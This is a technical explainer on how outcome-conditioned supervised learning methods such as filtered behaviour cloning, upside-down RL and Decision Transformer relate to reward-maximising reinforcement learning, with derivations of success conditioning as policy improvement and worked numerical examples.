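# How outcome-conditioned supervised learning relates to reward-maximising reinforcement learning

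## What are the two kinds of training being compared?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible. As Sutton and Barto explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on the subject, the program is not told which actions are right and has to discover the rewarding ones by trying them. Supervised learning trains a model on examples that already include the right answer, such as labelled photographs, so that it learns to reproduce those answers.

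Outcome-conditioned supervised learning is a family of methods, most of them published since 2019, that apply supervised learning to reinforcement learning problems. A program acts, its designers record what it did and how things turned out, and a model learns to imitate the recorded actions. The outcome is given to the model as an extra input, or used to decide which records to drop or give less weight. These methods are simpler to run than ordinary reinforcement learning and sometimes score as well, but it is much less obvious what they optimise.

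### The problem both address

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s,a) for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π(a|s) is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. (Many authors also discount, which means shrinking later rewards by a constant factor per step.)

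In a deterministic environment, an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, whereas in a stochastic environment it can lead to one of several at random. Text generation is deterministic. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) models the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the transition as appending that token to the text. A card game is stochastic. The difference matters when learning from outcomes, because a bad move in a card game sometimes wins by chance.

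Reinforcement learning theory uses expected returns to evaluate states and actions. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s when a given policy chooses all the actions. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would get on average from s.

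A small example makes these concrete. Take one state and three actions, with a single choice that either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). The policy that generates the data, which the literature calls the behaviour policy, picks the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The actions succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and those are their Q values. The value of the state is the average of Q under the policy:

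V = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.41

The advantages are therefore −0.21, +0.09 and +0.39. The behaviour policy takes the worst action half the time, and the best achievable success rate is 0.8.

### The standard route to the best policy

Policy improvement is a change of policy that raises, or at least does not lower, the expected return from every state. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Dynamic Programming* gives the theorem that makes such changes easy to find. Let π be the old policy and π′ the new one, and suppose that in every state

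Σₐ π′(a|s) Q(s,a) ≥ V(s),

where Q and V belong to the old policy. The left-hand side is the expected return from letting π′ choose once and then going back to π. If one such deviation does no harm, neither does a second one in the next state, by the same inequality, nor a third. Carrying on this way, π′ ends up making every choice, and its value is at least V(s) everywhere. The practical upshot is that one can compare actions using values computed for the old policy, without having to know in advance how the new policy will fare.

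The largest policy change the theorem supports is the greedy one, which puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q. In the three-action example, this raises the success rate from 0.41 to 0.8 in one step. With many states, changing the policy also changes the values, so policy iteration alternates between recomputing the values and making the policy greedy again. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, this must reach an optimal policy, because each round strictly improves the policy unless it is already optimal, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

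Sutton and Barto illustrate the improvement step on a four-by-four grid where every move earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches an exit corner. A walker that moves at random needs between 14 and 22 moves on average, depending on where it starts. A policy that is greedy with respect to those averages needs between 1 and 3. One round of improvement is enough to reach an optimal policy here, but in general the theorem guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

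Policy iteration in this pure form needs a complete model of the environment, which practitioners rarely have. Most modern methods approximate it from experience in one of two ways, and many algorithms combine the two. Some methods fit a value function, often by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. Policy-gradient methods estimate the derivative of the expected return with respect to the policy's parameters and adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the return. Both approaches are notoriously hard to tune, which is a large part of the appeal of avoiding them.

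### Imitation, and what it leaves out

The supervised counterpart is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded states and actions by making the recorded actions as likely as possible. With discrete actions the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the policy gives the recorded action a probability near 1, and adds more as that probability falls towards 0.

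Cross-entropy has a close relative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q (a second distribution here, and nothing to do with action values):

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, and KL(P‖Q) is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under P. The cross-entropy of a model equals the entropy of the data (its irreducible randomness) plus the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. Since no model can change the entropy of the data, lowering the cross-entropy loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

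Suppose a model of the behaviour policy in the example starts by giving each action probability 1/3. Its cross-entropy is log 3, or about 1.099 with natural logarithms. The entropy of the behaviour policy's own probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is about 1.030. The difference of 0.069 is the KL divergence, and it is the most that training can take off the cross-entropy. Training does not use reward, and once it has removed this difference, the model picks each action as often as the behaviour policy does and also succeeds 41% of the time.

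So training has to take the reward into account somehow, and it is not clear that a supervised method can. Sutton and Barto, in their chapter *Multi-armed Bandits*, distinguish instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner did, from evaluative feedback, which only grades the action taken. In the example, a success after the second action shows that it worked that time, but not whether the third action would have worked more often. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, quote Barto and Dietterich (2004) on whether a reinforcement learning problem can be turned entirely into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this."

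Training the model to predict which action was taken in a situation, given the outcome that followed, avoids the objection because every record then contains the correct answer. As Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observe in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, a mediocre trajectory is a poor example of how to maximise reward but a good example of how to get that mediocre amount. Using records in this way is called hindsight relabelling, and it goes back to Kaelbling (1993), who used it with ordinary value-based reinforcement learning.

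Training on such records is supervised in a fairly strict sense. The target is a recorded action, so it stays fixed while the model learns, whereas in temporal-difference learning the target includes the model's own changing estimate. The basic method needs neither a value function nor a policy gradient, although it still uses gradient descent to minimise the imitation loss.

Many of these methods, however, work in rounds, with each new policy collecting the data used to train the next, so the targets stay fixed only within a round. Some variants also use a value function. Kumar and colleagues found that their method worked better when they conditioned on an estimated advantage instead of the return, and they estimated the advantage by fitting a value function with temporal differences.

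### The methods

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, sort the field into conditional, filtered and weighted imitation, according to how the outcome enters.

Weighting came first. In reward-weighted regression (RWR), a policy imitates all its sampled actions, each weighted in proportion to the reward that followed it or to an increasing function of that reward. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, derived RWR from a framework by Dayan and Hinton (1997) and applied it to robot arm problems where the reward immediately follows each action. After about two hours of training, a simulated three-joint arm tracked a figure of eight with motor commands almost identical to the analytically optimal ones.

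The conditional methods appeared almost simultaneously at the end of 2019. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed giving rewards to the agent as commands, such as a desired amount of reward within a given time, instead of predicting them. Srivastava and colleagues turned this into a working algorithm, upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL). Kumar and colleagues independently developed much the same idea, using a policy that takes the desired return or advantage as an input. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), in which the outcome is a state, in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. The agent tries to reach a goal, treats its trajectory as a demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended up, imitates that demonstration, and tries again.

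*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the architecture behind GPT language models to the same task. The model reads a sequence of states, actions and the returns still to come, and predicts the next action. At test time, the user enters a high return and the model continues the sequence. Chen and colleagues worked offline, on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) fits these methods into one scheme, in which GCSL is a slightly restricted version of UDRL and Decision Transformer is essentially a single round of UDRL.

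Filtered behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, discards the trajectories with low returns and imitates the rest. Language-model developers do this on a large scale when they fine-tune a model on its own successful outputs. Russo's examples include STaR (2022), which trains a model on its own chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), where the same step helps to stabilise reinforcement learning.

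### The puzzle

Chen and colleagues open their paper by contrasting Decision Transformer with earlier approaches that "fit value functions or compute policy gradients". They write that their model "simply outputs the optimal actions". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces the method as sequence modelling that replaces the value updates used in policy iteration and the methods derived from it.

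On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, scored so that 100 is expert level, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a strong value-based method, and 46.4 for plain behaviour cloning. On the Atari game Qbert, it scored only 15.4, against 104.2 for Conservative Q-Learning. In a toy problem, it was trained only on random walks over a graph, and it generated shortest paths when conditioned on the highest possible return. The result is striking, but a fixed graph is deterministic, so luck in the environment never made a walk in the data short.

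The word "optimal" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the literature. Srivastava and colleagues concede that UDRL does not formally maximise expected return. Kumar and colleagues reported a significant performance gap between their method and the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the day. Ghosh and colleagues proved that GCSL optimises a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, but such a bound can be loose. These methods neither estimate the value of an action nor follow the gradient of the return, so it is fair to ask what makes the return increase and how far it can go.

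That puzzle contains three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Does one round of training improve the policy? In the three-action example, this asks whether the success rate after training is above 0.41.
2. Does repeating the process reach the reward-maximising policy? Here that means a success rate of 0.8. A method could improve a little in every round and still level off at 0.6, or improve in the first round and get worse in the fifth.
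3. Does the trained system pursue reward? This one concerns the system itself and not its score. A policy might collect the maximum because it represents reward internally and selects actions for the sake of it, or because training left it with habits that happen to pay.

Srivastava and colleagues showed that agents trained with their conditional method adjust to later commands, so a user who asks for a smaller return can get one. Such an agent follows the return the user requests, which need not be high.

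## What policy does the supervised loss produce?

Training on outcomes has a definite target, and it takes only a short calculation to find it. Write o for the outcome, which may be a success, a goal or a return. The model π(a|s,o) takes the state and the outcome and gives each action a probability. Its loss is the cross-entropy of ordinary behaviour cloning with one extra input,

L(π) = −E[ log π(a|s,o) ],

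where the average runs over the states, actions and outcomes that the behaviour policy produces.

Suppose the data are unlimited and the model can represent any policy. The loss then splits into a separate problem for each pair of state and outcome, because changing the model's probabilities for one pair leaves all the others alone. Within a pair, the only part of the cross-entropy that training can reduce is the KL divergence from the recorded actions to the model, which reaches zero when the model gives each action the frequency it has in the data. The minimiser is therefore

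π(a|s,o) = P(a|s,o),

where P stands for frequencies under the behaviour policy. This is the conditioned policy. It acts as the behaviour policy did on those occasions when it was in state s and outcome o followed.

The learned policy depends on the loss. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Decision Transformer can also be trained with a squared-error loss when actions are continuous, such as motor torques. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average recorded action. If half the successful runs passed a tree on the left and half on the right, the average action steers into the tree. Everything below assumes that the model learns the whole distribution of actions.

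It also assumes that the outcome sometimes occurs. If no recorded trajectory reached a return of 500, the loss has no term for that input, and the model's output for it depends on how the network generalises. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes conditioning on a return far above any in the data as asking the model to extrapolate.

### The derivation by Bayes' rule

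Conditional frequencies do not yet show whether the policy is any good. For that, consider the probability that the behaviour policy β, in state s, takes action a and outcome o follows. One can factor it in either order:

P(a,o|s) = β(a|s) × P(o|s,a)

P(a,o|s) = P(o|s) × P(a|s,o)

The two right-hand sides are equal. Dividing by P(o|s), which has to be positive, gives

P(a|s,o) = β(a|s) × P(o|s,a) / P(o|s).

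The denominator is the average of P(o|s,a) over the behaviour policy's actions. An action therefore gains probability if the outcome follows it more often than this average, and loses probability if the outcome follows it less often. An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero.

P(o|s,a) is the probability of the outcome after taking a once and then carrying on with the behaviour policy. The action value Q(s,a) has the same structure of one chosen action followed by the old policy, and for a success event the two are the same number. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected return is the probability of success, so P(success|s,a) = Q(s,a) and P(success|s) = V(s). Substituting these gives the form in which Russo states the result:

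π₊(a|s) = β(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

The conditioned policy is therefore the behaviour policy reweighted by its own action values, even though training never fits a value function. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) describes how to recover those values up to a factor that depends on the state. The method trains one model with the outcome as an input and another by plain behaviour cloning. Dividing the first model's action probabilities by the second's gives Q(s,a)/V(s), which ranks the actions within a state but can't be used to compare states unless V is also known.

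Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, apply the same formula to any non-negative rewards, received at any step. They note that the new policy then need not be a conditional distribution. The update still makes sense as a reweighting, but collecting successes and copying them is no longer enough to carry it out.

Data from several policies can make an action look better than it is. Suppose the records mix games by strong and weak chess players, and the strong players happen to favour a particular opening. The opening will seem to raise the chance of winning even if it makes no difference, because the players who chose it were more often strong and also made the later moves. Russo's remedy is to let the state include the full history. The mixture then behaves like a single policy that tends to play like a strong player after an opening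 strong players favour, and Q is the action value of that policy.

### The three-action example

Imagine 1,000 attempts by the behaviour policy in the three-action example, with each action succeeding exactly as often as its probability implies.

| Action | Times taken | Successes | Conditioned policy | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 100 | 0.244 | 0 |
| Second | 300 | 150 | 0.366 | 0 |
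| Third | 200 | 160 | 0.390 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 410 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth column is each action's share of the 410 successes. The formula gives the same numbers: for the third action, 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.41 ≈ 0.390. The new policy's success rate is

0.244 × 0.2 + 0.366 × 0.5 + 0.390 × 0.8 ≈ 0.544.

That is a clear improvement on 0.41, and Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. But the improvement closes only about a third of the gap to 0.8, which the greedy step reaches immediately.

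The greedy step uses only the ranking of the actions, so it does not matter how rarely the behaviour policy took the third action (though Brun and Sun's version requires that it was taken sometimes). Conditioning multiplies the old probabilities by Q/V, so the new policy still depends on how often the behaviour policy took each action. The third action's probability almost doubles, but from only 0.2. The first action is the worst of the three, but it keeps nearly a quarter of the probability because the behaviour policy took it often enough to produce 100 of the successes.

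The loss rules out the greedy policy. That policy always takes the third action, so it gives zero probability to the other two, which account for 250 of the 410 successful records. Since −log 0 is infinite, the policy with the highest possible reward has infinite loss on the successful data. More data or a larger network would not change this, because 0.544 is already the result of fitting the data perfectly.

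### When the outcome is a goal or a return

With goals, the outcome is a state that the agent reaches later, and the meaning of the conditioned policy depends on how "later" enters the training data. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a rule that looks ahead a random number of steps k, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ, and labels the current action with the state found there. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so near states get picked more often than distant ones. The probability that the label is a particular goal g is

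P(g|s,a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₖ γᵏ 1(sₖ = g) ],

where sₖ is the state k steps ahead and 1(sₖ = g) equals 1 if that state is the goal and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is a discounted sum of rewards, with a reward of 1 − γ for every step spent at the goal. So P(g|s,a) is again an action value of the behaviour policy, this time for a reward that the labelling rule created.

With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to the goal in two steps, after which the agent stays there, has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. One that takes five steps has a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the behaviour policy took these two actions equally often and had no others, the conditioned policy would take the quicker one about 58% of the time. But an action that reaches the goal in two steps and then leaves for good has a value of only 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, because this reward measures time spent at the goal, not whether the agent ever arrives.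 In practice, the records often come from attempts at many different goals. The action values are then those of the mixture of all these attempts, which matters once training repeats.

Returns change the picture more. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy conditioned on an exact return g as

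π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

Decision Transformer fits this formula if the state includes all past observations, actions and rewards. At test time, each reward received is usually subtracted from the target, so that the target covers only future rewards.

The factor P(g|s,a) is now the probability of one particular return, whereas Q is the mean over all possible returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues connect this probability to distributional reinforcement learning, which models the whole distribution of returns after an action instead of only its mean. When returns vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the probabilities with densities.

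An action can have the highest mean return but zero density at the requested return. Suppose one action always returns 6, while another returns 5 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their means are 6 and 2.5, yet a policy conditioned on a return of exactly 5 always takes the second action, since the first never returns 5. This is the right choice for a user who wants exactly 5, although it succeeds only half the time. Conditioning on "at least 5" makes the outcome a yes-or-no event again, and the factors become 1 and 0.5. These are action values for a reward of 1 for reaching the threshold, not for the original reward. Conditioning on the exact return, the threshold or the success event gives the same policy only when the return must be 0 or 1, as in the three-action example. These differences affect what happens when the requested return is very high.

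### Filtering or conditioning

Filtered behaviour cloning trains only on the successes, while a conditional model trains on everything and the user then sets its outcome input to "success". The two look like different methods, but the conditional model's loss is

L = P(success) × (loss on successes) + P(failure) × (loss on failures).

A fully expressive model can minimise each term separately. The first term is the filtered loss multiplied by a constant, so it has the same minimiser, and both methods learn action probabilities of 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390. The conditional model also learns a separate policy from the failures. The three actions have 400, 150 and 40 failures, so this policy chooses them with probabilities of about 0.678, 0.254 and 0.068 and succeeds 32% of the time. It is never used when the user asks only for success. The same argument applies to returns, provided the filter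 and the request select the same event.

The conditional model and the filter differ when the outcomes share parameters, as they do in a neural network. If the model is a table with separate entries for success and failure, a failed record has no effect on the success entries, even when data are limited. A shared network can use failed records. For example, a walking robot that eventually fell over may have moved its legs sensibly for most of the run. In the analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a filter that keeps the top tenth of N trajectories learns from N/10 of them, while the conditional model learns from all N.

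Sharing one model across outcomes hurts performance if the model is too small, since it has to represent how actions vary with the outcome as well as with the state. If the network ignores the outcome input altogether, the best it can do is the average of the success and failure policies, weighted by 0.41 and 0.59. That average is the original behaviour policy, so the success rate returns to 0.41. A filtered model cannot fail in this way because it needs no outcome input.

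Choosing how many trials to discard therefore involves a trade-off between bias and variance. Eysenbach and colleagues show this on a one-dimensional grid where the task is to move far to the left or far to the right. They compared counting every state on the correct side as a success with counting only the outermost states, which meant discarding many trials. The stricter rule produced worse policies when there was little data but better ones when there was plenty.

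Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the methods on nine walking and running datasets, after moving all the reward to the end of each trajectory. Filtered cloning of the top 10% with a small network averaged 78.2, and Decision Transformer trained on everything averaged 75.4. Because those two differ in architecture as well as data, it is more informative to compare the ordinary Decision Transformer with one trained on the filtered data, which averaged 72.9. On two robot-arm tasks with yes-or-no success, the filtered Decision Transformer did better than the ordinary one, with average success rates of 0.91 and 0.86. The walking and running gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, and the robot-arm gap is about as large as that variation, so neither result is firm evidence that the methods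 learn different policies.

Keeping the poorer data clearly helped in one language-model experiment. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compares models trained on only the top tier of quality-labelled text with models trained on lower tiers as well. All the versions kept their labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of discarding data. Beyond about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, further training on the top tier alone made the model worse, while the versions with more data kept improving. The corpus was fixed and the models passed over it up to eight times, and under those conditions a strict filter leaves a large model with too little to learn from. The parallel with outcome-conditioned learning is loose, because the labels graded text and did not record the outcomes of actions.

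## Does one round of conditioning on success improve the policy?

In the three-action example, one round of conditioning on success raised the success rate from 0.41 to 0.544. Russo proves that, under assumptions listed at the end of this section, a round never lowers the success rate from any state of any Markov decision process. He also calculates the gain, which depends on how much the behaviour policy's own random choices affect whether it succeeds.

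### The gain from a single choice

The conditioned policy is π₊(a|s) = β(a|s) Q(s,a)/V(s), where Q and V belong to the behaviour policy β. Writing Q as V plus the advantage A gives

π₊(a|s) = β(a|s) × (1 + A(s,a)/V(s)).

The ratio A/V is the relative advantage of an action. For the three actions it is −0.512, +0.220 and +0.951, so the third action's probability rises by 95%.

Now let π₊ make one choice in state s, with β making all the later ones. The expected gain is the average advantage of the actions π₊ picks:

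Σₐ π₊(a|s) A(s,a) = Σₐ β(a|s) A(s,a) + Σₐ β(a|s) A(s,a)²/V(s).

The first sum on the right is zero, because an advantage is a deviation from β's own average. Dividing the rest by V(s) turns the gain into a proportion of the old success rate:

Σₐ π₊(a|s) A(s,a)/V(s) = Σₐ β(a|s) (A(s,a)/V(s))².

The right-hand side is the variance of Q over β's actions divided by the square of its mean, or the squared coefficient of variation. Russo calls it the action-influence, I(s). It is zero if all the actions β takes in s succeed equally often, and grows as their success rates spread out relative to their average.

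Action-influence also measures how far the policy has moved. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence of a policy π from β in state s is

χ²(π‖β) = Σₐ β(a|s) (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)².

For the conditioned policy, the expression in brackets is A/V, so this is the same sum as before. In every state, then,

relative advantage = χ² policy change = action-influence.

The running example confirms it:

| Action | β | π₊ | A/V | π₊ × A/V | β × (A/V)² |
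|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.244 | −0.512 | −0.125 | 0.131 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.366 | +0.220 | +0.080 | 0.014 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.390 | +0.951 | +0.371 | 0.181 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.327 | 0.327 |

The fifth column sums to the relative advantage, and the last column sums to both the χ² change and the action-influence. The success rate should therefore rise by 32.7%, and 0.41 × 1.327 is indeed 0.544.

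### Why the true value cannot fall

Most tasks involve a series of choices, and the new policy makes all of them. The policy improvement theorem covers this. If π₊ makes only the first choice, the success rate from s goes from V(s) to V(s) + V(s)I(s), which cannot be lower because I(s) is an average of squares. Since this holds in every state, π₊ does at least as well as β from wherever the first choice leads, and so

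(V₊(s) − V(s)) / V(s) ≥ I(s) ≥ 0,

where V₊ is the value under the new policy.

The gain can exceed I(s). Suppose an agent must pass two stages to succeed. In each stage, a careful action passes with probability 0.8 and a careless one with probability 0.4, and the behaviour policy chooses them equally often. It passes each stage 60% of the time and succeeds overall 36% of the time. The relative advantages are +1/3 and −1/3 in both stages, so the action-influence is 1/9. The conditioned policy is careful two-thirds of the time, which raises the pass rate to 0.667 per stage and the overall success rate to 0.444. This is a 23% increase. The inequality guarantees only 11% because the bound at the start does not include the improvement in the second stage.

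Brun and Sun prove that their extension to other non-negative rewards never lowers the value. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, show that multiplying the old policy by any non-negative increasing function of the advantage improves it, or at least does no harm, because this shifts probability from worse actions towards better ones. Success conditioning is distinctive because it gets this function from the outcome data, without estimating an advantage, and because the size of the gain has a simple expression.

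### The optimisation problem it solves

Some reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far the policy can move in each round. The reason lies in an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), known as the performance difference lemma. Write ρ(π) for the overall success rate of a policy π, A(s,π) for the average advantage of π's actions in s, and d_π(s) for the expected number of visits π makes to s in one trajectory, which is called its occupancy. Then

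ρ(π) = ρ(β) + Σₛ d_π(s) A(s,π).

To use this for choosing π, one would need to know which states π will visit, and that usually means running it. The common workaround is to use the old policy's visits instead:

L(π) = Σₛ d_β(s) A(s,π).

This is the first-order approximation to the improvement. It is accurate when the two policies visit much the same states but can be badly wrong otherwise. Trust-region methods therefore maximise L(π) over policies within some distance of β, called the radius.

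Russo's main theorem is that the conditioned policy exactly solves a problem of this kind:

maximise L(π) subject to Σₛ d⁺(s) χ²(π‖β) ≤ Σₛ d⁺(s) I(s).

Here d⁺(s) is the expected number of visits to s on β's successful trajectories. The constraint sums the policy change over states, giving more weight to states that successful trajectories visit often. The radius on the right is the action-influence summed with the same weights.

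The proof needs one fact about these weights. Successful trajectories over-represent states from which success is likely, in proportion to the value of the state:

d⁺(s) = d_β(s) V(s)/ρ(β).

Substituting this into the objective gives L(π)/ρ(β) = Σₛ d⁺(s) A(s,π)/V(s). Now let u = π/β − 1 be the proportional change in an action's probability, let g = A/V be its relative advantage, and give each state–action pair the weight w = d⁺(s) β(a|s). The problem becomes

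maximise Σ w u g subject to Σ w u² ≤ Σ w g².

If we picture u and g as arrows, the objective is largest when u points the same way as g and is as long as the constraint allows, which is the length of g. The best choice is therefore u = g. (Formally, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ w u g ≤ √(Σ w u²) √(Σ w g²).) Setting u = g gives π = β(1 + A/V), which is the conditioned policy. This is a valid policy. Its probabilities sum to one because g averages to zero under β, and none is negative because g is never below −1.

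Part of this was already known. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2018) studied a single-state problem with a χ² penalty on policy change, multiplied by a constant η. If η is large enough to keep every probability positive, the solution is β(1 + A/η), and setting η = V gives success conditioning. With many states, η would have to equal V(s) in each state. Russo's weights achieve this with a single constraint, because d⁺(s) is proportional to d_β(s)V(s).

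The theorem is weaker than it may appear, because almost any reasonable reweighting solves some constrained problem if the divergence and radius can be chosen afterwards. Here the radius is exactly the distance that the conditioned policy moves, whereas the designer of a trust-region algorithm would set it to keep the approximation accurate. The identity is more useful in practice because it predicts how much a round will gain.

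### Lucky trajectories and the new policy's own

The weights d⁺ come from old trajectories that succeeded, and the new policy may visit the same states at different rates. In the two-stage task, every successful trajectory reached the second stage, so d⁺ is 1 there. The behaviour policy reached it 60% of the time, and the conditioned policy reaches it only 66.7% of the time, because the successful trajectories got through the first stage partly by luck and the new policy can copy only their choices.

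The exact gain depends on the states that the new policy visits:

ρ(π₊) − ρ(β) = Σₛ d_{π₊}(s) V(s) I(s).

In the two-stage task, this is 0.36/9 + 0.667 × 0.6/9 ≈ 0.084, which matches the rise from 0.36 to 0.444. The first-order approximation, which uses the behaviour policy's visits, gives 0.080.

The difference between d⁺ and the new policy's occupancy does no harm when the conditioning is exact, because π₊ is then correct in every state. It can do harm when the model is imperfect, because the model is trained on successful trajectories but its errors affect performance in the states the new policy visits.

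In a deterministic environment, the two occupancies are the same if all trajectories start from one state. If the final state also determines whether the attempt succeeded, one round of exact conditioning raises the success rate to 100%, provided the old policy sometimes succeeded. For example, suppose a language model answers a question that a program marks right or wrong, and the whole answer is treated as one action. Every answer then has a Q of either 0 or 1, and conditioning removes all the wrong answers. The success rate also reaches 100% when each token is treated as an action, because π₊ reproduces the distribution of successful answers exactly. If the old model was right 10% of the time, the action-influence over whole answers is 9, which means a relative gain of 900%.

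*RL's Razor* (2025) describes this filtering step as a projection: among all distributions that produce only correct answers, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the old model. Real fine-tuning falls well short of 100% accuracy because the model trains on a limited number of answers to a limited number of questions and has to generalise to the rest.

### When a round achieves almost nothing

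At the other extreme is Russo's two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions. The first arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505, and the behaviour policy picks each half the time. Its success rate is 0.5. Since the average is 0.5 and each arm starts with probability 0.5, the conditioned policy picks the arms with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Its success rate is

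0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005.

The best possible rate is 0.505, so the round closes 1% of the gap, even with unlimited data. A learner that estimated the two success rates and chose the better arm would close the whole gap, but it would need about 20,000 pulls of each arm to distinguish the difference from chance.

The relative advantages here are ±0.01, so the action-influence is 0.0001. Success barely depends on which arm was chosen, so the successful attempts contain the two arms in nearly the same proportions as the full data. Always choosing the second arm would require a χ² change of 1, ten thousand times the radius.

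This is due to the radius of the constraint, not the choice of χ² divergence. Belousov and Peters point out that, for small policy changes, a family of divergences that includes KL is approximately proportional to χ², so all of them lead to nearly the same update. If a designer set the radius of a KL constraint to 0.01 on the same bandit, the policy would choose the better arm 57% of the time and close about 14% of the gap.

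The arms differ by one percentage point, but action-influence depends on the difference relative to the average. Suppose the arms succeed with probabilities 0.005 and 0.015 instead. The average is 0.01 and the action-influence is 0.25. The conditioned policy now chooses the better arm three times out of four, which raises the success rate to 0.0125, halfway from the average to the better arm's rate. Because Q cannot exceed 1, conditioning can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/V. One round can therefore at most double an action's probability if the policy succeeds half the time, but can multiply it by up to 100 if the policy succeeds 1% of the time.

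A very small step doesn't mean that the policy is nearly optimal. A policy that always takes the same action has zero action-influence, even if that action is terrible, because its data contains no other actions to compare it with.

A larger step is possible with the same training. Frans and colleagues raise the reweighting factor to a power w, so conditioning on success gives a policy proportional to β(Q/V)ʷ. They use a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. The model learns to predict actions both with and without the outcome as an input, and at test time the user amplifies the difference between the two predictions. In the bandit, w = 100 would put 88% of the probability on the better arm and close 76% of the gap, but it would also magnify any error in the learned ratio. In their experiments, performance improved with stronger weighting up to a point and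 then deteriorated. On some goal-reaching tasks, the method succeeded twice as often as ordinary goal-conditioned cloning.

### Predicting the gain before deployment

Measuring the gain directly requires running the new policy, and computing action-influence requires Q, which these methods avoid estimating. The χ² change can be computed from the action probabilities of the old and new models alone. By the identity, it equals the other two quantities, so Russo proposes using it to predict the improvement without collecting new trajectories.

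The procedure uses successful trajectories of the old policy that were held out of training. At each state along a trajectory, one runs both models and computes

Σₐ (π₊(a|s) − β(a|s))² / β(a|s).

Adding these up along each trajectory and averaging over trajectories estimates L(π₊)/ρ(β), the first-order gain relative to the old success rate. In the two-stage task, every successful trajectory contributes 1/9 + 1/9, so the predicted gain is 22%, slightly below the true gain of 23%. The prediction can also be too high if the new policy spends less time than the old one in the states where choices matter most.

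The sum has to run over all the actions, including those the trajectory did not take. Actions on successful trajectories follow π₊, not β, so using only the recorded action over-represents the actions whose probability rose. In the three-action example, this gives 0.435 instead of 0.327.

The prediction's accuracy also depends on training, because the identity holds for the exact conditioned policy and a trained model only approximates it. A model that has overfitted to a few hundred successes will have moved far from β, with no guarantee of a matching gain. A model that stopped training too early will have moved very little, even if the action-influence is large. Russo leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

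### Comparison with KL trust regions

The best-known trust-region method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015), limits KL(β‖π), the divergence of the old policy β from the new policy π. This is infinite if π never takes an action that β sometimes took. Mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO, 2022) instead limits KL(π‖β), which stays finite if π drops an action but is large when π often takes an action that β rarely took. The same is true of the χ² divergence, but it rises much faster as π takes β's rare actions more often.

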